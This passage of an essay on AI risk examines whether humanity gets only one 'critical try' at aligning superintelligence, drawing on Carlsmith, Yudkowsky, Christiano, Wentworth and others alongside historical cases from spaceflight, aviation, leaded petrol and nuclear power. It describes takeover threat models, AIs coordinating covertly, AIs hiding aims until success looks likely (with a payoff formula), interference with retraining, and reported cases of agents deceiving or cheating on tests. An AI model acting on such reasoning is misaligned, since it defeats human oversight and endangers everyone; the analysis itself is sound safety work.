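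Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced a much larger case in 1942, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air and destroy all life. Testing a smaller bomb first wouldn't have ruled this out, because a larger one might still have ignited the air. Hans Bethe and others settled the matter by calculating that burning air would radiate energy away faster than the reaction produced it. The first bomb test, in 1945, was a critical try for the whole planet, but the risk was very small.

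Having one chance is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely, and the five steps don't establish how likely it is. The methods might work easily. Training might also rarely produce AIs that hide their aims, in which case a company could be safe without knowing how to remove such aims. But a company that relied on this without good evidence would be gambling, even if nothing went wrong.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

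Carlsmith connects the first critical try to the first decisive strategic advantage, a position from which one or more AIs could disempower humanity if they tried. Before AIs have this advantage, people can be safe because an attempt would fail, but afterwards people are safe only if those AIs don't try. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Who has the advantage | What it takes to end in disaster | How people might avoid it |
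|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single AI |
| Several AIs able to coordinate | All of them try, and they work together | Depend less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and deny them private ways to communicate |
| Several AIs acting separately within a short period | All seek power at about the same time, with no agreement between them | Hard to avoid; being able to deal with many failures at once would help |
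| Several AIs acting separately over a long period | They seek power one after another, faster than people recover | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Copies of a model count as one AI here if they work towards the same outcome, but would count as several if each cared only about its own survival.

The first row is the usual story of AI takeover, and it may be the most avoidable. If capable AI is spread among many companies and governments, and defences keep improving, perhaps no single system will ever be able to take over. Carlsmith thinks people should aim for this. But the obvious way to hold back a powerful AI is to use other powerful AIs. A government might need a superintelligent defender to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and an army equipped with AI to resist another army that has it. It would then rely on the defenders not to join the attackers, which is the situation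 in the second row.

People could limit that dependence by using programs that have no goals of their own or tools whose behaviour they can verify, and by favouring technologies that make defence easier than attack. AIs also need a way to reach an agreement without anyone noticing. Blocking such contact may work for systems slightly beyond human ability, but probably not for systems whose messages people can't understand.

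The AIs in the third row need no agreement, because a single event could prompt them all to act. A war or natural disaster might weaken governments and give many AIs the same opportunity. One AI's visible attempt might also prompt others to act, either to share in its success or because they expect a crackdown if it fails. If one AI escapes from its developer, people may regain control of it before a second escapes six months later, but probably not if the second escapes three days later.

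There could be several first critical tries, and people might not know that one was happening. The chance that a takeover would succeed will probably also rise from one model to the next, with no definite moment when an AI gains the advantage. People could also lose control before any AI has that advantage. For example, a company might be able to shut down a system that worries it, but keep it running because a rival would otherwise get ahead.

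### Two lost space probes

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay uses historical cases to explain why ordinary precautions don't give people a second chance. One case is NASA's Viking 1, which landed on Mars in July 1976. Nobody could repair it there, so its engineers designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery, and the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and months of attempts to reach it failed.

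Yudkowsky concludes that a repair mechanism doesn't make a remote machine accessible, because the mechanism can break too. The case supports this well, and it suggests that people should protect their means of correcting an AI even more carefully than the rest of the system. The danger is greater with AI because, unlike a battery program interfering with an antenna, an AI might have a reason to interfere with its own retraining.

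Viking 1 is much weaker evidence that projects with one chance usually fail. NASA had planned for 90 days on the surface, and the lander worked for more than six years. Its landing also had only one chance to succeed. The Soviet Union had tried four times to land a probe on Mars, and the only one to land intact stopped transmitting within two minutes, but both of NASA's Viking landers succeeded. Engineers can also often repair spacecraft remotely. In 2024 they restored contact with Voyager 1, about 24 billion kilometres away, after a memory chip failed, by sending commands that moved the affected code to other parts of the memory.

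NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators had no wreckage to examine, but thought it most likely that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past valves during the 11-month flight, then mixed and burst the pipes when the system pressurised its tanks. NASA knew the relevant physics and chemistry, had experience of earlier probes, and had tested the equipment on the ground. Yudkowsky argues that this knowledge, experience and testing nearly made the mission succeed, but were not enough. AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood the valves on its spacecraft.

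The investigators also concluded that NASA had relied too heavily on equipment and procedures from satellites near Earth. The valves were good enough for a few days in space but not for 11 months. This strongly supports step 4, because the difference between the two kinds of mission must have looked modest to experienced engineers.

But NASA could try again. Mars Global Surveyor carried several of the same kinds of instrument, reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years. Mars Observer could not be recovered, and its loss ended some scientists' plans, but NASA also learned from it how to build the next probe. The case shows how knowledge can fail to transfer, but it doesn't settle whether a failure with AI would be final.

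### The Maginot Line

After the First World War, France built a chain of forts along its border with Germany. It left the hilly, wooded Ardennes lightly defended because commanders expected French troops to have time to arrive before an army could get through. German tanks entered the Ardennes on 10 May 1940, and three days later German troops crossed the river Meuse, behind the forest. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

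Yudkowsky uses this defeat to answer people who say that AI won't be a one-chance problem because there will be many smaller tries. France could lose a skirmish without losing the war. It had fought Germany before, and the invasion was continuous, with one battalion following another. None of that gave France time to rebuild its defences after seeing where they were weak. People can sometimes fix many parts of a project without being able to repeat the whole. An entrepreneur, for example, may redesign a shoe twenty times but be unable to start over once the money runs out.

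The case illustrates well that a gradual change can still be too fast to learn from. It doesn't show that good tests are impossible, because French commanders had a useful one. In a 1938 exercise, General André-Gaston Prételat estimated that a German force could reach the Meuse in 60 hours. The high command discounted this estimate, which proved close to what happened. That is a warning to AI companies that run good tests and then explain away the findings.

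Some readers of the essay corrected its account of the forts. French planners expected the forts to push a German attack towards Belgium, where the main French army could meet it. The Germans did go round the strongest forts, and France lost because its army was in the wrong place. Another reader pointed out that Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked. Having only one chance therefore doesn't rule out good odds. But in war one side's failure is usually the other's success, whereas everyone could fail to align a superintelligence. France also had allies, who liberated it in 1944, while humanity has none to rescue it.

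### Ten dollars and a billion

Nobody would trust a person with a billion dollars just because they had repaid a ten-dollar loan, since a thief has little reason to steal ten dollars and an excellent reason to look honest. Yudkowsky points out that this is true even though it is the same person in both cases and they haven't become any cleverer.

A small calculation shows what this does to tests on AI. Suppose an AI with harmful aims would gain $V$ from a successful takeover and lose $L$ if it tried and failed, compared with continuing to behave. If $p$ is its chance of success, trying is worthwhile only when

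$$pV > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{V+L}$$

If an AI would gain as much from a successful takeover as it would lose from a failed one, it will wait until its chance of success is above 50%. Successive models might have chances of 1%, 5%, 20%, 45% and 55%. The first four would behave well, and the fifth would try to take over. Behaviour would change suddenly even though ability had grown steadily from model to model.

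The calculation assumes that an AI judges its chances correctly and waits for a good one, which present models often don't do. The Claude agent that invented a second user on GitHub did so when people could still catch it, and models that cheat on programming tests do it constantly. If weak models with harmful aims act too early, developers get evidence while failures are still survivable. However, developers who train away every failure they catch may be left with models that either have good aims or are better at waiting.

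The comparison with money also leaves out most of a bank's precautions. Banks give employees larger responsibilities gradually, audit their accounts, and require a second signature for large payments. AI companies could take similar precautions, and they can also run repeated tests on a model that a bank can't run on an employee.

A takeover would also be a first try for the AI, which couldn't rehearse it against real governments. Its plan could fail for the same sort of reason that Mars Observer did. That would be little comfort if the plan involved an engineered virus, which might kill people even if the AI never gained control.

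### The moon landing

People sometimes get complicated things right on the first try. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing of July 1969, which worked because NASA had learned enough from less dangerous attempts. Five robotic Surveyor craft had already landed on the Moon. Astronauts had orbited the Moon, tested the lander near Earth, and flown it to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface.

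NASA also learned from a failure in a rehearsal that month. Controllers called off a simulated landing because of a computer alarm, and were told afterwards that they should have continued. They then drew up a list of alarms they could ignore. Similar alarms went off several times during the real descent, and the controllers let the astronauts carry on.

Carlsmith therefore thinks the important worry about AI is whether people can likewise learn enough in safer settings that are sufficiently like the dangerous one. The claim that they can't is separate from the claim that there will be a first critical try, and it needs its own argument.

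The rehearsals worked partly because the Moon's gravity was the same whether or not anyone was about to land. NASA also understood the basic principles of spaceflight before it began. *Irretrievability* argues that good engineers succeed at one-chance projects largely by choosing projects of this kind. Aerospace engineers asked to build a contagious virus that reversed ageing would refuse, because no amount of checking can replace a theory of how such a virus would work. Yudkowsky thinks that a safe superintelligence is at least as far beyond present understanding. The moon landing shows that first tries don't always fail, but it doesn't show that AI developers are in NASA's position.

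In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he objects that Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that people can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot by building small examples of alignment failures, setting standards that nobody yet meets for understanding a model's inner workings, and studying AIs that aren't yet dangerous but change their behaviour to look aligned.

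He also disputes the size of the gap in step 4. He argues that developers train AI continuously as it becomes more capable, so they only have to carry their methods from each model to the next, never directly from a very weak system to a very strong one. If that is right, comparing an early chatbot with a superintelligence exaggerates the problem because it ignores the models in between.

In his newer essay, Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experience has some value. He grants that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the lessons of previous probes, but maintains that those lessons weren't enough. This brings the two men's views closer, but they still disagree about how much people will have learned by the time it matters.

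Christiano also concedes that an AI company can sell useful products without solving alignment, so nothing may force it to solve the problem until it is too late. An airline, by contrast, can't sell tickets if its planes keep crashing, so its engineers have to find out why. He thinks this difference makes it vastly harder to get institutions to act well, but has less effect on the scientific problem.

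### Does gradual progress give people more tries?

Barnett and colleagues think it is a mistake to draw a sharp line between "before" and "after". A long range of intermediate systems lies between an AI that can do nothing to resist people and one that can easily take over the world. They compare these systems to Microsoft, which is harder to shut down than a tool but couldn't conquer the world. Such AIs would sometimes resist control successfully, and people would see what had gone wrong and correct it.

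They give the example of using genetic engineering to make people more intelligent. After many generations, the engineered people could probably defeat everyone else. It would still be odd to say that humanity had only one try at making the process safe, because each generation would reveal problems before the next was engineered. They add that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. During that time, OpenAI released models, found problems and fixed them, without discovering a general solution to alignment.

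Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow progress would not help. They imagine people trying to enslave young dragons. Once the dragons are fully grown, they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you", however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether more time would help make them safe.

They are right that the dragons illustrate a claim without giving evidence for it. The genetic engineering example also has a weakness, because engineered people who were unhappy with the programme might not say so until they were numerous, and by then they would be running the laboratories. A continuous range of abilities gives people more chances to see problems only if problems appear throughout the range. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is evidence that repeated correction works, but all of it comes from models that had no serious prospect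 of defeating their developers.

The same disagreement came up after the book was published. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance. In Collier's view, the one-chance argument works only if today's AIs are so different from a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing, an assumption the book barely defends.

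Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, replied that present work could be relevant and still be insufficient. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers would know a lot about spacecraft, but they would still have only one attempt. If people build a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, they may learn something useful, but in Harms's view they will have attempted an easier task than the real one.

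The asteroid example separates the number of tries from how much people can learn in advance. In 2022 NASA practised on a harmless asteroid, Dimorphos, by crashing the DART spacecraft into it, which shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. The lessons should be useful against a dangerous asteroid because it would obey the same laws of motion. With enough warning, people could also send several missions, because a failed mission would use up time but usually wouldn't prevent the next one. A failed superintelligence might well prevent the next attempt, so Harms is claiming more than the truism that extinction is permanent.

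Clara Collier's reply to Harms challenges step 1. Harms defines the dangerous system as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, so it could take over by definition. But an AI could be far better than human experts and still fail to take over, because success also depends on the world it faces. For example, the slow experiments that Luuk describes might delay a plan to use new biological weapons. Collier expects a wide range of abilities at which AIs surpass experts but cannot take over alone, and says the outcome in that range will depend on how people respond.

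Collier and Harms agree on more than their exchange suggests. Collier accepts that the risk is unacceptably high, and objects mainly to the book's claim that every present plan is certain to fail. Harms accepts that a long period with weaker AIs would help. Harms seems right that failures with weaker AIs count as practice, not as further attempts at the final task. But Collier is right that a long enough period of practice could make the final task much less of a first try, depending on how much people learn during that period.

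### If alignment is only as hard as a steam engine

Even an easy problem can be dangerous if people get only one attempt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has said that if companies only had to train away misbehaviour they could easily detect, aligning AI would be no harder than inventing the steam engine. He would not expect them to fail in that case.

But the inventors of the steam engine had many attempts. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. High-pressure steam could melt the solder in its joints, and later inventors, starting with Thomas Newcomen, found better designs. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle to haul cannon. According to a story first recorded about thirty years later, one of his vehicles went out of control and hit a wall.

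Suppose that in 1765 somebody has to build the first steam vehicle, and will die if it has a serious fault. They can study steam pumps, but pumps stand still, so studying them wouldn't teach the builder that a vehicle needs good brakes. Brakes aren't hard to invent, but the builder could easily die anyway, because the need for them only becomes obvious once the vehicle is moving.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a company has a model that is nearly powerful enough to take over. The company finds out how the model was hiding its aims, aligns it, and trains a much stronger successor. The old methods fail on the new model because of a problem that researchers could fix in a week if they knew about it. But the new model passes the tests that caught the old one, so nobody knows the problem exists.

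Using AI to help with alignment would be more likely to succeed if alignment were an easy problem, but the method would still be untried, and failure could be final. Companies might also know what to do and skip it because a competitor was close behind.

Steam engines are an imperfect comparison because AI researchers can deliberately look for new kinds of failure, while the imagined inventor has only pumps to study. A small vehicle on a track would have shown the need for brakes. The example still shows that an easy technical problem can be dangerous if safe experiments don't reveal the faults that would later kill people.

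### How much carries over

Both sides accept that there could be a critical try and that work on weaker AIs helps. Much of the remaining dispute is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones.

In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Sam Marks wrote that each level of capability carries some probability of a catastrophe that people can't recover from. In his view, preparation with weaker AIs reduces that probability by an amount that depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. The process ends, he wrote, either in such a catastrophe or when people can safely leave the problem to AIs that will handle it well.

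The table shows this for ten generations of AI, using invented numbers. The first generation carries a risk of either 20% or 2%. After each success, the risk for the next generation either stays the same or falls to four fifths or half of its previous level, depending on how much people have learned.

| Risk left for the next generation | Chance of catastrophe over ten generations, starting at 20% | Starting at 2% |
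|---|---|---|
| All of it | 89% | 18% |
| Four fifths | 61% | 9% |
| Half | 35% | 4% |

Learning greatly reduces the total risk, but it can't undo a high risk on the first critical try. In the bottom row, more than half of the total risk comes from the first generation. The table may be too optimistic, because risk never rises in it from one generation to the next. A stronger AI might be more dangerous than its predecessor despite what people had learned, and then later generations would contribute the most risk.

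Yudkowsky argues that transfer will be too weak because the change from an AI that can't take over to one that can will be far greater than the change from NASA's test chambers to space, and because developers understand AI much less well than NASA understood spacecraft. Marks answers that the essay doesn't address the best reasons for expecting preparation to work, so it doesn't change his estimate. The historical cases can't settle this because they don't provide a figure for the table. They show only that transfer can fail even when experts understand both settings, as it did with Mars Observer, and that it can succeed on a first attempt, as it did on the Moon.

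More realistic tests would make the decisive occasion less of a first try, provided that the AI couldn't recognise them as tests. Monitoring and backup defences would make it less critical, because people could catch a failure before it became permanent.

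## What learning by trial and error requires

Carrying a lesson over to the next system is only one of the things that have to go right when people learn from failure. Trial and error is a loop. Someone tries a design, sees it fail, finds out why, changes the design and tries again. The loop can break at any of these steps, so it has six requirements:

1. People survive the failure and can afford another attempt.
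2. They can see that something has failed.
3. They can find the cause.
4. They learn the lesson before they take the next step.
5. The lesson still holds for the next system.
6. Somebody has to act on it, even if they would rather not.

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), a study of how the United States regulated dangerous technologies, Morone and Woodhouse name two conditions for trial and error to work well. Errors must be bearable, and clear information about them must arrive fairly soon. The list above splits the second condition into parts that can fail separately. It also adds two requirements that matter when the product keeps changing and when the people who could fix it profit from not fixing it.

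Whether a failure is survivable depends partly on the size of the trial, so a chemist with a new explosive starts with a gram. How easily people notice a failure depends on the kind of harm. Nobody overlooks a collapsed bridge, but persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against asbestos took longer.

The cause of a result can be unclear even when the result is obvious. Morone and Woodhouse imagine a police department that puts more officers in the subway, after which crime falls. The extra officers may have caused the drop, or an improving economy may have. If the department wrongly credits the officers, it will copy the tactic elsewhere and be surprised when it doesn't work. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that governments have tended to manage risks better when the causal mechanism was well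 understood, even if the technology was new.

A lesson that takes a year to learn is of little use to a company that releases a new model every two months. When time is short, people can sometimes run several trials at once. The Manhattan Project had no time to try methods of enriching uranium one at a time, so it pursued several in parallel. This works when a failed trial costs only money, but if each trial is dangerous, running them together multiplies the danger.

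The failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows that a lesson learned on one system may not transfer to another. Its engineers reused guidance software that years of successful flights had shown to work, but only on Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up sideways speed faster than the old one, and during its launch in June 1996 this produced a number too large for the software to store. The guidance system shut down, and the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

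People can also understand a problem and fail to act on it. American fruit growers were still spraying apples with arsenic in the 1920s, although health inspectors in Boston had found some fruit in 1919 with more than twenty times the residue considered acceptable in world trade. The US Department of Agriculture spent about a decade trying to educate growers, with little success. Then the British government threatened to ban American produce, and the apple shippers' association took steps to limit the arsenic on exported fruit. Apples sold in the United States improved more slowly because farmers had a strong lobby in Congress.

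### How airliners became safer

In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first model of jet airliner, broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers modified them to deal with every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March, and two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

This time the aircraft stayed on the ground until investigators had an explanation. The navy raised much of the first wreck from the seabed. Engineers put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out to imitate changes in cabin pressure. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal tore near the corner of a window. Repeated stress had weakened it, a problem that none of the earlier modifications had addressed. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft, and its competitors used the findings too.

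Under current international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and can ground aircraft. The separation matters because a crash may be partly the regulator's fault. The board can't enforce its recommendations, but the government has to respond to them.

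Airlines also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the incident and United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the scheme in 1976. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have filed more than two million reports, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly.

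Researchers at MIT calculated how the risk of dying on a commercial flight has changed worldwide.

| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 1 per 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million |

The risk of airline travel fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century. Learning from accidents doesn't explain all of the decline, because engines, radar and weather forecasts also improved. But in the most recent period the risk was more than 30 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest, although airlines everywhere can buy the same aircraft. Poorer airports and older fleets explain some of the gap, and weaker enforcement probably explains some of the rest.

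Even in aviation, finding the main cause of a crash in time does not always prevent another. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Within two weeks Boeing and the FAA had warned pilots that a faulty sensor could make the aircraft push its own nose down. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and in March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

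### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year, fumes at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive killed five workers and poisoned dozens more.

The manufacturer of tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, suspended sales while a committee of experts investigated its safety for the US Surgeon General. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that harm might appear after longer exposure or wider use, and asked for further studies. Sales resumed, and for about four decades the companies that made and sold the additive paid for most of the research on its safety.

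In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans typically carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By then American regulators had started to restrict leaded petrol, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce smog. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

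People survived this failure and eventually corrected it, but nearly every other requirement was missing for decades. A child who loses a few IQ points looks like any other child, so parents and doctors couldn't see the harm. Researchers could see it only by comparing many children, and had to separate the effect of petrol from those of lead paint, poverty and other factors. Drivers burned more leaded petrol every year while the evidence accumulated. Nobody was obliged to carry out the further studies the committee requested, and the companies best placed to do so had the most to lose from the results.

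### Technologies too dangerous for a full trial

Wolf Häfele, a physicist who had led West Germany's work on fast breeder reactors, thought a nuclear reactor accident could be so bad that nobody could accept learning from one. "Every country is too small for that," he wrote in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973).

Instead of testing a whole reactor, engineers usually test parts such as the pressure vessel, pump and control rods separately, then calculate how they will behave together. But the calculation depends on their understanding of how the parts interact, which may be wrong. A test of the whole reactor would include the interactions, but Häfele pointed out that it would show only that one device worked at one time and place. Morone and Woodhouse similarly argue that a meltdown could take so many courses that even several deliberate meltdowns would leave most of them unexamined.

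Engineers can make the calculated risk as small as they like by adding safety devices, but they can't make it zero. Häfele called the domain below whatever level they reach "hypotheticality". Arguments about it stay inconclusive because experience can't settle them. He could only suggest comparing the remaining risk with familiar ones and holding formal debates in which opponents must answer each other's specific objections by a deadline, as they do when a government licenses a reactor. Such debates can expose bad reasoning, but they can't replace the missing experience.

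Learning from reactor accidents has proved somewhat more feasible than Häfele expected. Reactors melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and the industry learned from all three. Chernobyl was terrible, but people survived to learn from it. His argument applies fully only to a technology whose first bad accident would leave nobody able to do so.

David Collingridge's dilemma, that people understand a technology's harms only when it has become hard to change, describes leaded petrol well. By the 1970s refineries and engines depended on the additive. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he also proposed remedies that later writers often neglect. Since people can't foresee the mistake, he recommended choosing technologies that will be easy to correct. People can keep several alternatives available, prefer many small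 units to a few large ones, and favour designs that still perform tolerably after an error. For example, a city with fifty small power plants can quickly close a bad one, but a city that depends on a single large plant will tend to find reasons to keep it running.

### Making errors bearable

Morone and Woodhouse studied how American regulators handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They began with the common view that regulators had done badly, but were surprised by how sensible many of the methods were. They argue that regulators should still use trial and error when a technology is dangerous, but should first change the conditions so that they can do so safely.

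They recommend protecting against the worst outcome and erring on the side of caution, then reducing uncertainty through tests and experience. Nobody can investigate every risk, so regulators also have to decide which to examine first. As regulators learn more, they tighten or relax the original precautions. The rules that followed the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering came closest to this ideal. Biologists ran experiments designed to produce the worst results they feared, and officials relaxed the precautions step by step when those results didn't appear.

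This worked partly because genetic engineering was easy to contain and test, as Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge. Chemicals released into the atmosphere can't be contained in the same way. Their optimism also rests on the absence of catastrophes in the United States, but that is a narrow sample, and a good record can mean that harm hasn't shown up yet. In 1984, a pesticide chemical leaked from an American company's plant in Bhopal, India, and killed several thousand people. Morone and Woodhouse also thought damage to the ozone layer might be somewhat less than scientists had first expected, although British scientists had reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985.

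### The case against trials without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought the greater danger was refusing to take risks. He made the argument in a letter to *American Scientist* days after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) wrote, "Without error there is no learning." If people must guarantee that something will do no harm before they try it, they can't try anything new, and he doubted that the steam engine would have passed such a test. Early versions are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them and fix what breaks.

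Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harm, from resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected harm. Society needs both, but the possible harms are endless, so trying to prevent them all uses up money and skill that people will need to recover from the ones they didn't foresee.

Refusing one risk also usually means accepting another. In an example from Häfele's paper, critics of nuclear power had scaled down from the effects of much larger doses to estimate how many cancers its routine radiation would cause. At the stricter limit that American regulators had proposed, this method gave about 120 cases a year in the United States. Häfele applied the same kind of reasoning to sulphur dioxide from burning fossil fuels and got about 60,000 deaths a year. Both figures are shaky, but a country that gave up reactors and burned more coal would not have avoided risk.

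Wildavsky developed the argument in his 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*. Reason's review of the book, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, says he valued a society in which very large numbers of people make small experiments and some of them come to grief. His case is strongest for trials of this kind, because when one inventor's engine explodes, thousands of other inventors can learn from it. The case is much weaker when a single trial puts everyone at risk, because a failure could leave nobody to be resilient. Wildavsky accepted a version of this. In his letter he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy supply, and in the book he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His warning still applies to trials that don't risk harm on that scale, including experiments with AIs too weak to do much damage.

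### Wentworth on how the loop breaks

The alignment researcher John Wentworth shares this confidence in trial and error but draws a gloomier conclusion. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that if people can make AI safe by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong, they will probably do so and survive. The cases in which AI kills people will mostly be those where this process fails, so he thinks researchers should concentrate on them. The familiar examples are a sudden jump in ability and an AI that deliberately hides its aims, but Wentworth adds several that require neither.

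The simplest case is a problem that training hides. If a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, some will fix faults, but others will just stop the program from reporting them, which doesn't help customers. Wentworth thinks training an AI on human ratings has a similar effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters, including mistakes they tend to overlook. The training removes the visible problems and makes the remaining ones harder to find. This can happen even if the AI is neither clever nor deceitful.

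This is a strong argument against using the same measure for training and checking, but a weaker one against any training on human ratings, because the executive could also ask the customers. Aviation partly remedied concealment through NASA's reporting scheme, which protects people who reveal problems, whereas the executive's bonus rewards people who hide them. A related objection is that real organisations constantly hide problems and humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that twentieth-century organisations lacked the means to wipe everyone out.

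People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it and shares the plans. The generator works perfectly, but the builder never thought to ask whether others could easily turn it into a bomb, and testing it as a generator would not have prompted the question. Asking an AI which questions to ask doesn't fully solve this, because people may be unable to judge its answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it gives visions of distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right.

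Wentworth uses leaded petrol as a historical example because only decades of large-scale use could reveal its harm. That is true of the effect on children's intelligence, but it understates the responsibility of the people involved. Everyone knew that lead was a poison, and doctors including Alice Hamilton, an authority on industrial disease, warned about the fuel in 1925. They knew roughly what harms to look for, but nobody was required to look for them.

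Wentworth's last kind of failure, which he takes from Paul Christiano, concerns goals that people can't measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote can't test advice this way, because Bob may be pleased with bad advice. Trial and error will then improve whatever people can measure, such as Bob's satisfaction, even after that measure stops tracking what they wanted. The engineers who tested the Comet never had this difficulty, because they knew they wanted the aircraft to stay in one piece.

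### When the loop half works

Few real cases are as clear as these examples. American farmers made a long series of mistakes with pesticides, and people slowly corrected many of them. Beekeepers noticed dying bees soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s. Sceptical entomologists netted a tree with bees inside and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling fruit growers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming. Other lessons took much longer, but Morone and Woodhouse conclude that delays slowed the learning without preventing it, and that most Americans in the 1980s were probably safer from pesticides than a generation earlier.

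Max Harms objects to Wentworth in this way in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines a careful team with an AI that is about as capable as a large group of very bright people and has been imperfectly trained to accept correction, and asks whether the team could gradually make it safer. He lists all the problems Wentworth raises and agrees that they are serious, but doubts that any is certain to be fatal. He says many fields make progress despite similar problems.

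Harms gives the team a 75% chance of getting past sudden jumps in ability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 30% for confusion about the goal. Multiplying these gives about an 11% chance of getting past all three. The figures are guesses, and multiplying them assumes the three dangers are independent, which they may not be. A team that is good at uncovering deception might also notice a sudden jump, which would raise its overall chance.

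Wentworth replies that most fields do not muddle through. He thinks some avoid the problem, for instance because enough customers can recognise a bad product, while the rest either make little progress or only appear to make it. The history of pesticides is evidence against such a sharp division, because shoppers couldn't taste arsenic and the industry still changed, with help from beekeepers, inspectors and a foreign government.

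But the six requirements differ in what happens when one isn't met. If a cause is hard to find or an official is slow to act, learning takes longer and harm builds up in the meantime. People can often withstand this, as they could with pesticides. A failure that nobody survives ends the process, however good the reporting was. So a process that only partly works can be good enough while failures stay small, but it becomes steadily less adequate as the possible damage from each failure grows.

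### How much a clean test shows

If people can't afford a failure in use, they can try to find it in tests first. How many successful tests would be enough? Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of trials, and the result of one trial doesn't affect another. The chance that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who have seen $n$ successes can ask how large $p$ would have to be for such a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

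$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
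| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. The table assumes that no trial fails. If one does, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. If engineers then fix the fault, they need to start counting again, because the repair may have introduced a new one.

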